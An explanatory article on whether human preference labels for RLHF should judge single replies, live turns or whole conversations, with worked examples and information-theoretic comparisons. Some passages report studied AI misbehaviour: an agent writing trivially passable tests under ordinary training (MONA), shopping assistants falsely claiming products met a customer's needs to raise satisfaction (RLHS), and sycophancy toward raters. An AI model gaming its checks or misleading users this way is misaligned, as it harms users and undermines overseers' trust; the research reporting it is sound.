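# Rating single turns or whole conversations: the unit of judgment in human preference data

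## The choices a rater can be asked to make

A chat assistant is a large language model trained further to answer people's requests instead of merely continuing their text. Part of that further training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), relies on human judgment. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect preference data, a record of which outputs people liked better, and use it to fit a reward model, a second model that reads a piece of text and returns a number predicting how well people will like it. Finally, they have the assistant generate replies, score them with the reward model, and adjust the assistant to make high-scoring replies more likely. Raters mostly choose between outputs because, as Lambert notes, people find it far easier to tell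 a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

When someone asks a single question, the rater judges the answer. In a conversation, the assistant may reply many times, so whoever designs the data collection has to choose a unit of judgment, meaning the stretch of conversation to which one label applies. The designer also decides whether raters give scores or make comparisons, and whether they hold the conversation themselves or read someone else's. Below, a turn is one assistant reply, and the context is everything said before the reply being judged.

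### From choices to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical account of paired comparisons. It gives each item a score r and ties the chance of a preference to the gap between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a one-half probability of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a probability of about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Developers usually build the reward model from a language model by adding one small layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of the text into a single number. Training then adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. If the model gave A an 88% chance, the penalty is about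 0.13 if the rater chose A and about 2.1 if the rater chose B.

Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, so adding the same amount to both leaves every prediction unchanged. This matters a lot when A and B are replies that share a long conversation history.

### Three units, on one conversation

In an invented conversation with six assistant turns, a woman asks for a plan for four days in Georgia at the end of April. She means the country, but her message could equally mean the US state. The assistant does not ask which, and in turn 1 it plans four days in Savannah. She corrects it, and turn 2 is a sound plan around Tbilisi. She then asks how to reach Kazbegi, a mountain town to the north, and in turn 3 the assistant recommends a direct train, although Kazbegi has no railway. She does not notice the error and asks about packing, which turn 4 covers well. When she later mentions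 that she cannot find a timetable for the train, the assistant apologizes in turn 5 and gives directions by minibus. Turn 6 is a complete day-by-day itinerary with no errors.

One way to get a label from this conversation is to stop at the third message and have someone judge only the reply to it. This is a judgment of a single response in a fixed context, because the earlier messages were written or recorded beforehand and nothing the rater does will change them. A recent example is NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which has over 40,000 comparisons. The team took openings from public logs of real chats, generated two replies to the last message with two different models, and asked three to five outside annotators per sample which was better. Many of the logs contained replies by ChatGPT, which the team did not want in its data, so it had other models rewrite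 the intermediate assistant turns and showed annotators only the new versions. The user's later messages, however, were still responses to the original turns. In the Georgia conversation, a regenerated first turn might well have assumed the country, and the woman's correction would then make no sense.

The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes static settings, where the transcript stays the same whatever the model replies, from interactive ones, where the next user message depends on the reply.

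Live turn-level labels are interactive. The person holding the conversation judges each reply as it arrives. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected data this way at Anthropic for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers wrote a message, saw two replies, chose one and continued from there. A conversation typically gave about four comparisons, and the Georgia conversation would give six.

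A dialogue-level label is a single judgment of the whole conversation after it has ended. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) compares this design with the live one, using chatbots of the BlenderBot family from 2020 and conversations of six messages a side. Workers in the live comparison were asked, "Which next response from your partner would you prefer in a long conversation?" Workers comparing finished conversations were asked, "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" Asking the second question assumes that a conversation's quality is more than the sum of its turns.

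Names for these units vary between papers. Smith and colleagues use the terms single-turn, per-turn and per-dialogue evaluation. *InterMT* (2025), a project on conversations that mix text and images, uses "prefix preference" for a choice between replies to the same conversation history and "chain-based preference" for a choice between complete conversations.

### Rating or comparing

Raters can judge any of the units with a rating, which scores one item on a scale, or with a comparison, which records which of two items is better. The two are easy to confuse because comparisons often use a scale too, but the number in a comparison describes a pair. Lambert gives a five-step comparison scale running from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-step version with no tie. Wang and colleagues used six steps, from −3 to 3 with no zero.

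Ratings are easy to understand and absolute, so a reply that scores 2 out of 5 is poor whatever the alternatives were. But people are unreliable at absolute judgments. *Open-Domain Conversational Agents* (Roller, Boureau and colleagues, 2020) lists several problems with rating the chatbots of that time. The first system a rater sees affects their scores for later ones, and the pool of raters shifts over time, so old systems must be rated again alongside each new one. Comparisons avoid much of this but record only relative merit. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer need not be correct, and sometimes every answer on the screen is wrong.

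Comparisons also suit the Bradley-Terry formula, which takes pairs. If several replies to the same message have scores, developers can turn ratings into pairs by matching the best-rated reply with a lower-rated one, as UltraFeedback did. They can't do this when a live rater scores one reply per turn. The woman planning her trip gives six scores, but each is for a reply to a different message, so no two make a like-for-like pair. Some newer training algorithms accept a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but developers still commonly train on comparisons and keep ratings as supplementary information.

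Researchers often drop steps from a comparison scale before training. Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers express how strongly they preferred a reply, then discarded the comparisons at the weakest step and treated the rest as equal. Wang and colleagues averaged the three annotations that agreed best, rounded the result, and left samples that came to zero out of reward-model training.

For the Georgia conversation, one plausible set of labels looks like this:

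| Unit of judgment | As a rating | As a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Single response in fixed context (third message) | 2 out of 5 for the train, after the rater has looked up the railway | Directions by road preferred to the train |
| Live turn-level | 2, 5, 5, 4, 3, 5 | Six choices, among them a Savannah plan over an Atlanta plan at turn 1, and the train over a minibus at turn 3 |
| Dialogue-level | 3 out of 5 for the conversation | A different conversation, which began with the assistant asking "country or state?", preferred to this one |

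In the live comparison at turn 1, both candidates assumed the woman meant the US state. She had to pick one, so a plan for the wrong continent went into the data as the chosen reply. At turn 3 she gave the false answer full marks because a train sounded comfortable and she had no reason yet to doubt it. The dialogue-level rating of 3 presumably reflects both mistakes, but it doesn't show where they happened. Working out which turns raised or lowered an overall rating is the problem of credit assignment.

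### Taking part or reading along

The disagreement over turn 3 in the table comes from who was judging. A live turn-level label comes from a participant by definition, while a reader who took no part in the conversation normally judges a single response in fixed context. Dialogue-level labels can come from either. In Smith and colleagues' study, workers rated a bot at the end of their own chat with it, while the people comparing whole conversations read other people's logs.

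That second arrangement, known as ACUTE-Eval, has two stages. Some people chat with the systems, and other people then compare the finished conversations side by side. Roller and colleagues identify the extra labour as its drawback, but researchers can use one log in many comparisons and compare new systems with old logs. Researchers also tried replacing the human chats by having each chatbot talk to itself, and the results agreed with those from human chats for most systems, though not all. Smith and colleagues caution that raters may find it harder to judge a conversation they were not in, and that it is hard to see how anyone could judge a conversation's interactive quality when no human steers it.

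A participant knows what she wanted, which a reader may not. The woman in the example knows at once that the Savannah plan is useless to her. A reader who sees only her first message and that reply can't know this and may well admire the plan, though the next message in the full transcript would reveal the problem. On matters of fact, the reader can be better placed. Wang and colleagues encouraged their annotators to check claims on the internet, whereas Bai and colleagues did not expect much fact-checking from people in the middle of a chat, and report that crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work. Instructions and pay explain some of that contrast. A participant could also look up a train, but she is busy planning a trip.

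Participants who write the prompts may also favour replies that flatter or agree with them, and a model trained on their choices could become sycophantic, a worry Lambert traces to the researcher John Schulman. Having someone else judge the replies would help, but it would make live collection close to impractical because the conversation could not continue until that person had chosen. Lambert treats the matter as open.

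### What the training data looks like

A comparison in fixed context turns almost directly into a training example, which holds the shared history, the chosen reply and the rejected reply. The reward model scores the history with each reply in turn. If raters choose among more than two replies, developers split the choice into pairs. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), the paper on DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, pairs the winning reply with every loser. Nearly two thirds of its comparisons offered four replies, and each of those yields three pairs.

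The history in such a pair is identical on both sides, and here the point about score gaps comes back. Write h for the history, and suppose the reward model adds some amount f(h), large or small, to every reply that follows h. The amount cancels:

[r(h, A) + f(h)] − [r(h, B) + f(h)] = r(h, A) − r(h, B)

Pairs that differ only in the last reply therefore don't show how good the history is. At turn 6 of the Georgia conversation, both candidate itineraries follow the wrong first guess and the imaginary train, so neither mistake can favour one itinerary over the other. The reward model may still learn something about what makes a history good by generalising from other examples in which raters judged a reply containing a similar mistake.

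Live comparisons go through one more step, called unrolling. A conversation with six choices becomes six training examples. The first contains the opening message and the two candidates for turn 1. The fourth contains everything up to the woman's question about packing, followed by the two candidates for turn 4. Developers mask the earlier turns, so the model reads them as input but the loss, which training minimizes, counts only the final reply. Lambert warns that careless unrolling can bias the data. One way is through length, since a twenty-turn conversation supplies twenty heavily overlapping examples and a quick question supplies one.

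After unrolling, a live comparison has the same format as one from a fixed context, and the two would be hard to tell apart from the file alone. They differ in where the history came from. In live collection, the chosen reply normally becomes the assistant's actual turn and the conversation continues from it. Smith and colleagues applied this rule in their evaluations, and Bai and colleagues applied it in collecting training data. The rule keeps the conversation coherent, but it also means that each label shapes the contexts of all later labels. Bai and colleagues' workers on helpfulness picked the better reply, which improved the conversations, while those on harmlessness, whose task was to provoke the model, picked the more harmful reply, which made the conversations worse. The team came to believe that this mismatch made it difficult to train a model that was both helpful and harmless,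 and advised others to have users continue mostly with the more beneficial reply.

The rule also means that the conversation never continues from a rejected reply. If one of the candidates at turn 1 had been the question "country or state?" and the woman had rejected it, nobody would have seen how smoothly the rest might have gone. The live label compares two replies at the moment they appear, and whether that is fair to a clarifying question is a separate dispute.

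Comparisons of whole conversations include the turns that follow each reply. In *MUSIC*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write the Bradley-Terry objective with complete conversations as A and B, so the reward model reads each from beginning to end and gives it one score. The two conversations may differ at every turn, including in what the user wrote. In the chain-based form of *InterMT*, they share only the opening question, so only the part of the score that depends on that question alone is certain to cancel. The Savannah plan and the train are now part of one of the conversations being compared and can lower its score. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) gives the usual reason for comparing whole conversations, which is that a reply's effect may show only later, and a rater judging the reply immediately would miss it.

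The formula needs no change for any of this. The obstacle is the labour, because a rater comparing two six-turn conversations must read twelve replies to make one choice. In the *MUSIC* paper, Li and colleagues call this kind of human annotation prohibitively expensive. They observe that widely used preference datasets consist mostly of single exchanges, or of longer conversations whose two versions differ only in the last turn.

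## Which behaviours each unit can and cannot reward

A rater can reward a behaviour only if they can see the evidence for it. For some behaviours, the reply itself is enough. Anyone who checks a railway map can mark down the reply about the train to Kazbegi without reading the rest of the Georgia conversation. For others, the evidence is in earlier or later messages, or spread thinly across the whole conversation, so whether the rater sees it depends on the unit of judgment.

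### Where the evidence lies

Backward-looking faults are failures to fit what came before, such as repeating earlier information, contradicting an earlier reply, or forgetting that the user asked for distances in kilometres. Raters labelling single turns can catch all of these if they read the history along with the reply. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) introduces ABC-Eval, a rating method that uses such labels. Students chatted with four open-domain chatbots from 2020 and 2021, and other people then recorded which of 16 behaviours occurred in each reply. A reply counts as a self-contradiction if the bot contradicts something it said earlier, as a partner contradiction if it contradicts or misremembers something the user said, and as redundant if it inappropriately repeats earlier information.

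Such labels can put the blame on the wrong turn. In the Georgia conversation, the assistant makes a mistake about the train at turn 3 and correctly withdraws it at turn 5. Read literally, the definition of self-contradiction fits turn 5. A developer who penalized every reversal would train the assistant to stand by its mistakes.

Some replies deliver little at first, and their value becomes clear only later in the conversation. A rater can tell whether a clarifying question helped when the user explains what she meant, whether a tutor's hint was better than giving the answer when the student solves the next problem alone, and whether a seller's opening bid was good when the buyer makes a counter-offer. A rater who judges the finished conversation has seen these later turns, while one who judges only the reply has to guess.

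Distributed traits, such as typical length, tone and variety, are patterns across replies. ABC-Eval, for example, records when a bot asks a follow-up question or switches the topic. Neither is a fault, but a bot that changes the subject in every reply is tiresome. Finch and colleagues therefore report the share of a bot's replies that show each behaviour, leaving others to decide what share is right. Similarly, a rater choosing between two replies may reasonably prefer the fuller one each time, but many such choices could produce an assistant that never answers briefly. A person who has read the whole conversation may notice the tedium, but will still miss a habit that shows only across conversations, such as telling the same anecdote to every user.

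Raters can score the same quality for each reply or for the whole conversation. Finch and colleagues had raters score eight qualities both ways, including consistency, relevance and proactivity. The two ratings are not equivalent. A reply is proactive if it moves the conversation forward, but a conversation in which every reply tried to do so might not be a good one.

### The argument against judging turn by turn

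Shani and colleagues make the case against turn-level labels in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*. It has four steps.

1. People hold many conversations to reach some goal, and only the full conversation shows whether they reached it.
2. The quality of a reply depends on what happens afterwards, and can change dramatically with it.
3. A rater who judges the reply when it appears has not seen what happens afterwards.
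4. The rater will therefore misjudge some replies, and the errors will lean against replies that pay off late. Shani and colleagues speak of "destructive biases" in the data.

Ratings of single turns can miss the value of a clarifying question. Users usually want a direct answer, but asking for details may be better if the assistant lacks the information to give a good one. A rater can hardly tell without seeing the user's reply and how it changes the assistant's answer. A seller's high opening price is also hard to judge from one message. It looks like a blunder because the buyer may walk away, but it leaves room to come down, and the final price may be higher than if the seller had opened with a modest one.

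The first step holds for conversations that have a goal, but less well for idle chat or a series of separate requests. The woman's question about packing, for instance, is settled as soon as the assistant answers it. The seller example also shows that judging the whole conversation does not settle whose interests count, a point that gets little attention in the paper. A seller comparing two finished negotiations would reward the high opening price, and the buyer might well mark it down. In the car-dealing task that Shani and colleagues used for some of their experiments, the reward is the sale price.

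The inference from the third step to the fourth is the weakest, because a rater who has not seen the rest of the conversation may still be able to predict it.

### A payoff example

Suppose a request has two equally likely readings. An answer to the right reading is worth 1 to the user and an answer to the wrong one is worth 0, so answering at once is worth 0.5 on average. If the assistant first asks which reading the user meant, it then answers correctly 19 times in 20, which is worth 0.95 on average. Subtracting 0.1 for the delay leaves 0.85, so the assistant should ask. The table shows which reply wins under each unit if raters make no mistakes.

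| What the rater judges | Direct answer | Clarifying question | Rater favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply, by what it delivers now (a reader unsure which reading is right) | 0.5 | −0.1 | The answer |
| One reply, by what it delivers now (the user, who knows what she meant) | 1 or 0 | −0.1 | The answer, even a wrong one |
| One reply, by its expected result (a reader) | 0.5 | 0.85 | The question |
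| One reply, by its expected result (the user) | 1 or 0 | 0.85 | The question only if the answer missed |
| Finished conversations, rated and averaged over many users | 0.5 | 0.85 | The question |
| Finished conversations, compared in pairs | 1 or 0 | 0.9 or −0.1 | The answer in 52.5% of pairs |

A reader who misses the ambiguity is in a worse position than the table suggests, because they will see the direct answer as a complete success.

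In the last row, the question wins only 47.5% of the pairs (0.5 × 0.95), although it is a much better policy and the rater has seen everything. When the assistant guessed right, the guess wins because the user got the same answer sooner. When it guessed wrong, the question wins unless the later answer also failed. A comparison records only which response won, so a loss by 0.1 counts as much as a win by 0.9. Real raters are less consistent when the payoffs are close, which helps the question. If they chose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with these payoffs as the scores, the question would win about 58% of the time.

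Rewarding every clarifying question would also be a mistake. If the likelier reading has probability p, answering at once is worth p and asking is worth 0.85, so asking is better only when p is below 0.85. Answering at once is worth more if the user can correct a wrong answer. Suppose p is 0.5, a correction reduces the value of the conversation by c, and the assistant then succeeds 19 times in 20. Answering at once is then worth 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.95 − c), which exceeds 0.85 when c is less than 0.25. In the Georgia conversation, the woman corrected the assistant in one message, so guessing may have been no worse than asking.

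*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) turns this reasoning into a working system. The system keeps a set of guesses about what the user wants, simulates the user's response to a question and to an immediate attempt, subtracts any penalties, and asks only if asking scores higher. On a benchmark of household tasks, it satisfied 56 to 59% of users' preferences, against 44% for a model fine-tuned to clarify, and asked about a fifth as many questions. In a question-answering test where users could easily correct the assistant afterwards, it often estimated that a question would add nothing. Language models played the users in these tests. The design shows that a turn-level rater would have to predict the user's answer, what the assistant would do with it, and what the user would have done about a wrong guess.

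### Raters who look ahead

Defenders of turn-level labels can reply that raters need only judge each reply by how the conversation is likely to turn out. Reinforcement learning has a name for that quantity, the Q-value:

Q^π(h, a) = the expected sum of all rewards from now to the end, if the assistant gives reply a after history h and then behaves according to π

Here π is the assistant's policy, the rule it uses to choose its later replies. In the payoff example, the Q-values are 0.85 for the question and 0.5 for the answer. Turn labels would be enough to improve the assistant if raters always preferred the reply with the higher Q-value under its current policy. A standard result is that an assistant that switches to the higher-valued reply in every context does at least as well as before from any starting point.

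Shani and colleagues rely on a result related to this one. Their algorithm starts from preferences between whole conversations, derives a Q-value for each reply, and improves the assistant reply by reply. They therefore accept that each reply has its own value, but they doubt that a person can estimate it immediately, so their algorithm infers it from how conversations end.

There is some evidence that people do look ahead. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, studied how people compare short stretches of an agent's behaviour. Most earlier work had assumed that people add up the rewards inside the stretch. Knox and colleagues imagine two clips of a speeding car. In one it heads for a brick wall but has not yet hit it, and in the other it escapes a crash with a scrape. Adding up rewards favours the first clip, because nothing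 bad has happened so far, and the researchers suspect that most people would choose the second. They propose that people judge by regret, meaning how far each action falls short of the best one available:

regret(h, a) = V\*(h) − Q\*(h, a)

V\* is the value of a situation if everyone acts as well as possible from then on, and Q\* is the Q-value on the same assumption. Two replies to the same history have the same V\*, so comparing their regrets depends only on Q\*. In the payoff example, the question has a regret of 0 and the answer has a regret of 0.35. When Knox and colleagues collected human choices in a simple grid game, the regret model predicted them better than summed rewards did, but conversations are much harder to foresee than moves on a grid.

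The asterisks mean that regret assumes the rater has an ideal assistant's future behaviour in mind. If the real assistant uses clarifications poorly and succeeds only 55% of the time after asking, then asking is worth 0.45 and it should answer at once. A rater who pictures a competent assistant will still reward the question, even though this assistant cannot yet benefit from asking it. A rater who knows the assistant's limits will reward the answer, but, as Shani and colleagues point out, that label will be out of date once training has improved the assistant.

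Raters may also be wrong about what will happen after a turn. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, describe a robot looking for treasure on a grid. A person who believes the grid wraps around, so that the robot leaves on the left and reappears on the right, will approve of a move to the left. If the grid doesn't wrap, a learning algorithm that assumes the person knows this will infer that they value the left edge for its own sake. In a chat, a rater who believes assistants never make good use of extra details might mark down clarifying questions, and the reward model could learn that people dislike being asked them.

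As a remedy, Marklund and Van Roy model a choice as the sum of two parts, the rewards so far and the rater's estimate of the rewards to come. They prove that, under their axioms, the first part recovers the rater's goals even if the second rests on false beliefs. The usual reward model for chat does not separate the two.

According to the survey *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), comparing actions by their long-term results is demanding for experts because they need to know those results.

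Some researchers nevertheless want the overseer to supply the foresight. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent on the immediate reward for each step plus an approval score, which is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. For the clarifying question, the reward would be −0.1 and the approval 0.95. The approval must not depend on what actually happens afterwards, which protects against schemes that unfold over several steps. In one test, an agent based on Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary training, which also credited the earlier step with the later reward, taught the agent to write tests that were trivial to pass. The agent trained on approval had a lower measured reward but did much better on a separate set of good tests.

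For conversations, this gives turn-level labels an advantage beyond convenience. A label on a whole conversation can reward any way of pleasing the user, including early replies that lower his expectations so that later ones impress him. A rater who judged each turn might not approve those early replies. But turn-level labels teach the assistant only strategies whose merit the rater can foresee. As an example of what a rater could miss, Farquhar and colleagues mention the move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that baffled top players and proved brilliant. They do not recommend their method for the AI systems available when they wrote.

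The reply being judged can also distort the rater's foresight. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants built on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, with a larger language model playing the customer. Only the assistant could see the features of the three products. A purchase that failed the customer's requirement was worth −1, no purchase was worth 0, and a suitable purchase was worth more the closer its price was to that of the cheapest suitable product. When the simulated customer rated the assistant right after the conversation, satisfaction rose throughout training while the real value of the purchases fell below zero. One assistant claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, though neither did. When the customer saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before rating, satisfaction and real value rose together. A smaller study with human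 participants also favoured the assistants trained with simulated outcomes.

In Liang and colleagues' study, customers gave their misleading ratings at the end of the interaction. Dialogue-level labels would have been misleading too, because a conversation about buying a television normally ends before the television arrives. If the woman had never looked for a timetable, she might have finished her conversation happy with the train.

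### Judging a reply after the next exchange

Researchers can also let the conversation continue briefly before they ask for the label. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, call this kind of label a double-turn preference. They suspect that assistants rarely ask clarifying questions because annotators, who see only the earlier context, prefer a complete answer that presumes what the user meant to a question that leaves the request unanswered.

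1. The assistant produces several candidate replies, some of them direct answers and some clarifying questions.
2. Several users, each with a particular reading of the request and an expected answer, respond to every clarifying question.
3. The assistant gives a final answer to each user.
4. Each candidate's score is the share of users who ended up with the answer they expected.
5. The candidate with the higher score becomes the preferred reply. If a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer wins, which discourages needless questions.

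The fourth step avoids the problem in the last row of the payoff table because it averages over users before it compares responses. With two equally likely readings, a direct answer satisfies one user in two and scores 0.5, while a good clarifying question can satisfy both. The tie rule gives delay almost no weight. If one reading has a probability of 0.9, this scheme would still rank a question that raises success to 0.95 above a direct answer, though a user who minds waiting might prefer the answer.

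Zhang and colleagues designed the scheme for human annotators but ran it with simulated ones, on short factual questions for which earlier datasets had collected several acceptable answers. They trained three base models of seven or eight billion parameters and tested them on 1,960 questions, 1,172 of them ambiguous. They measured performance with an F1 score from 0 to 100, which combines the share of a system's answers that users expected with the share of expected answers that the system gave. The Llama 3 model scored 24.8 when it always answered directly and 31.5 after fine-tuning to always ask. It scored 30.9 after further training with labels from a reward model fitted to 3.8 million single-turn preferences, and 36.5 after training with double-turn labels. The other two models scored 4 to 5 points higher with double-turn labels than with single-turn labels.

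These figures are limited evidence about when to ask, because the models in that comparison always asked and so learned from the labels which question to ask. A separate version could choose between asking and answering. Its Llama 2 model was right 61.9% of the time about when a direct answer would do, compared with 55.4% for random choice at the same rate. Its decisions matched human judgments of ambiguity only 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choice.

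The double-turn labels also rewarded exactly what the test measured, which the general-purpose reward model did not. Scores rose on unambiguous questions too, from 31.0 to 38.3 for Llama 2. The simulated user knows the target answer when it responds, so its response may contain hints, even though the researchers discarded any response that included the answer itself. A real user who didn't know the answer could not give such hints.

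The design covers one question and one response to it, so it would capture the benefit of asking "country or state?" but not the benefit of a hint that helps a student ten minutes later.

### What a label on the whole conversation misses

A dialogue-level label takes in all the evidence in a conversation, and its failures come from reducing that evidence to one judgment, which can hide a single serious error. For example, one reply in a cheerful fifteen-reply chat about foraging might identify a poisonous mushroom as edible. A rater who checks the claim gives that reply 1 out of 5 and the other fourteen 5 each. The average is 4.73, which rounds to 5, so the chat would score higher than a duller conversation with fifteen replies worth 4 each.

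Annotators may not average in this way, and one who has noticed the mushroom error may well rate the whole conversation badly. But to notice it, she has to check every claim in fifteen replies while also judging the conversation as a whole. Finch and colleagues instead split their 16 behaviours into eight tasks, so that an annotator looked for only a few faults at a time. Averaging turn labels dilutes an error just as much, but the separate labels still show where it was. After a favourable dialogue-level label, training can reinforce the error as well as the charm of the conversation.

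The label also reflects what the user did. The woman planning her trip corrected the assistant clearly and at once. A vaguer user might have struggled for several messages or given up, and would have left a lower rating for an assistant whose first reply was the same. When researchers assign users to assistants at random, such differences are noise that averages out over enough conversations, but any one pair of conversations with different users contains a good deal of it. Knox and colleagues make a related distinction between good decisions and good luck, such as buying a lottery ticket that happens to win. The right guess in the payoff example is also good luck, and a rater of the finished conversation rewards it. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on their instructions and the interface, so the designer has some control over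 which one they judge.

Comparing conversations of equal length can't show whether an extra turn is in itself good or bad. Suppose a conversation's score is the sum of a reward for each turn. Adding a constant c to every reward raises the score of an n-turn conversation by c × n, so the difference between two conversations of equal length stays the same. But an assistant's choice between asking one more question and finishing depends on the value of an extra turn. Knox and colleagues prove that when an agent can finish in different numbers of steps, the summed-reward model may fail to recover the true reward, even with unlimited data of the equal-length kind they assume.

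Comparing conversations of unequal length can account for the time and effort each turn takes, but it mixes this with the reasons users leave. One user may stop after two messages because she has her answer, and another because he is annoyed. A reward model that scores whole conversations could therefore learn to reward or penalise length itself, depending on which kind of user was more common in its data.

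When two conversations diverge early, their later replies can't be compared one by one. If one begins with "country or state?" and the other with a plan for Savannah, the third reply in the first conversation has no counterpart in the second. Finch and colleagues left turn-level comparisons out of their study because such comparisons need identical histories, which real conversations with different bots do not have. Whole conversations can still be compared, but it takes a large number of such pairs to show which replies made the difference. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (2025) describes learning from feedback that comes only at the end as particularly challenging, and notes that preferences between single actions avoid the credit-assignment problem.

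Researchers can restore the common history by forking a conversation. They take one context, generate two replies, continue both to the end, and ask which finished conversation is better. The label applies to the two replies, and the later turns serve as evidence, as in the double-turn scheme but over more turns. Shani and colleagues built such a baseline with simulated speakers and a language model as judge, but it did worse than training on comparisons of whole conversations. They suspect that the labels became outdated as the assistant changed, and that a fork compares only replies on the same path, not very different paths.

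Forking a conversation is awkward with real people, since nobody can hold the same conversation twice without remembering the first. A live comparison is the nearest practical substitute, but the user still remembers the rejected reply. *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (2025) gives a formal model in which the pair on display can itself change what happens next, as on a search page where the user sees both options. If the woman had read "country or state?" beside the Savannah plan and chosen the plan, her next message might have answered the question anyway. The conversation would then have recovered quickly, and a rating at its end would have credited the plan for a recovery that the question caused.

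## How much information one label carries

Any attentive rater will notice some faults, whether she judges single turns or whole conversations. For these faults, the choice between turn labels and dialogue labels depends partly on how much a developer learns from each label, because raters' time is limited. The quickest way to compare them is to count bits of information, which favours turn labels.

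A choice between two options carries at most one bit, the information in a fair coin toss. Six turn-level comparisons on the Georgia conversation can therefore carry up to six bits, compared with one bit for a single comparison of finished conversations. A finer scale raises the limit because a scale with n steps carries at most log₂ n bits, which is about 2.3 for a rating out of five and 3 for an eight-step comparison. Using the same scale for both units keeps the ratio at six to one.

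A choice between two replies can carry at most one bit, but an unpredictable label need not be informative. A rater who picks at random produces a full bit every time, yet those labels reveal nothing about the systems. Suppose system A leads system B by 0.2 at every turn on the Bradley-Terry scale, where the difference between two scores equals the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first. Raters then choose A's reply 55% of the time. If a developer initially thinks either system is equally likely to have this lead, one turn comparison gives them only about 0.007 bits of information about which one does, and six give about 0.04 bits.

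### One small lead, labelled four ways

Fisher information measures how sharply the probabilities of the possible labels change as an unknown quantity changes. The standard error of a good estimate of that quantity is roughly one over the square root of the Fisher information. Here the quantity is the lead per turn, d, which is 0.2.

1. Write k for the number of times d enters the rater's choice, so that the log-odds of choosing A are k × d.
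2. The probability of choosing A is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−kd)).
3. A small change in d changes p by k × p(1 − p) times as much.
4. The information is the square of that rate divided by the variance of the label, p(1 − p), which leaves k² × p(1 − p).

Information from independent labels adds up. In each row of the table the rater reads twelve replies, six from each system.

| What the rater does | k | p | Information about d | Repeats for a standard error of 0.1 |
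|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes six independent turn comparisons | 1 | 0.550 | 6 × 0.2475 = 1.49 | 67 |
| Compares the dialogues by summing the turns, with no more noise than for one turn | 6 | 0.769 | 36 × 0.1779 = 6.40 | 16 |
| Sums the turns, with noise that grows as the square root of length | √6 | 0.620 | 6 × 0.2356 = 1.41 | 71 |
| Compares the dialogues by averaging the turns | 1 | 0.550 | 1 × 0.2475 = 0.25 | 404 |

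A rater who sums the six turns makes a single choice based on a total lead of 1.2. If her only error is random noise at the moment of choosing, that noise is no larger for a conversation than for one reply. Her one label then gives about 0.22 bits about which system is better, more than four times the 0.04 bits from the six turn labels combined.

If she misjudges each turn a little, and independently, the six errors together have a spread √6 times that of one. The ratio of lead to noise is then 1.2/√6, or about 0.49, and the advantage is gone. A rater who forms an overall impression on the scale she would use for one reply sees a lead of only 0.2, and she gives one label where the turn rater gives six. We need data on how people weigh early and late turns to tell which of these raters is realistic, and several studies have measured this.

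All four rows also assume that the lead is the same at every turn and adds up across turns. A system that is better because it asks good clarifying questions may well lose the turn comparisons in which it asks them. In that case d is negative for the turn rater and positive for the dialogue rater, and collecting more turn labels would make the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

### When almost every label comes out the same

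Even if the rater sums without extra noise, the dialogue label loses its advantage in long conversations. With twelve turns, the total lead is 2.4, and one dialogue comparison gives 11.0 units of information, against 3.0 from twelve turn comparisons. With 24 turns, the total lead is 4.8, A wins more than 99% of the time, and the dialogue comparison gives only 4.7 units, against 5.9 from 24 turn comparisons. The dialogue label's information, k² × p(1 − p), peaks at a total lead of about 2.4. Beyond that, the labels are so predictable that the developer learns that A is better but little about how much better.

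Someone who only has to pick one of the two systems may not need to know how large the differences between them are. A label that is right 99% of the time is far better for this than 24 choices that are each right 55% of the time. A reward model does need the sizes of the differences, because the assistant trained on it will have to trade one quality against another.

Careless answers make lopsided choices even less useful. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing agents from human choices between short video clips. They assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice. Under that assumption, the dialogue comparison in the table falls from 6.4 units to 4.8, which is tolerable, but the dialogue comparison over 24 turns falls from 4.7 to about 0.6. When A nearly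 always wins, only the rare upsets show the size of its lead, and a careless answer looks just like an upset. The 24 single-turn comparisons fall only from 5.9 to 4.8.

Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, found the same effect in a formal model of learning from thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. An agent acts for H steps, the rater divides the episode into m equal segments, and each segment gets a thumbs-up with a probability that follows the logistic curve of its total reward. On long segments the totals are large, the curve is flat, and the label is nearly always up or nearly always down for good and bad actions alike. The bound on how much reward the agent loses while learning contains the factor

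exp(H × r_max / 2m)

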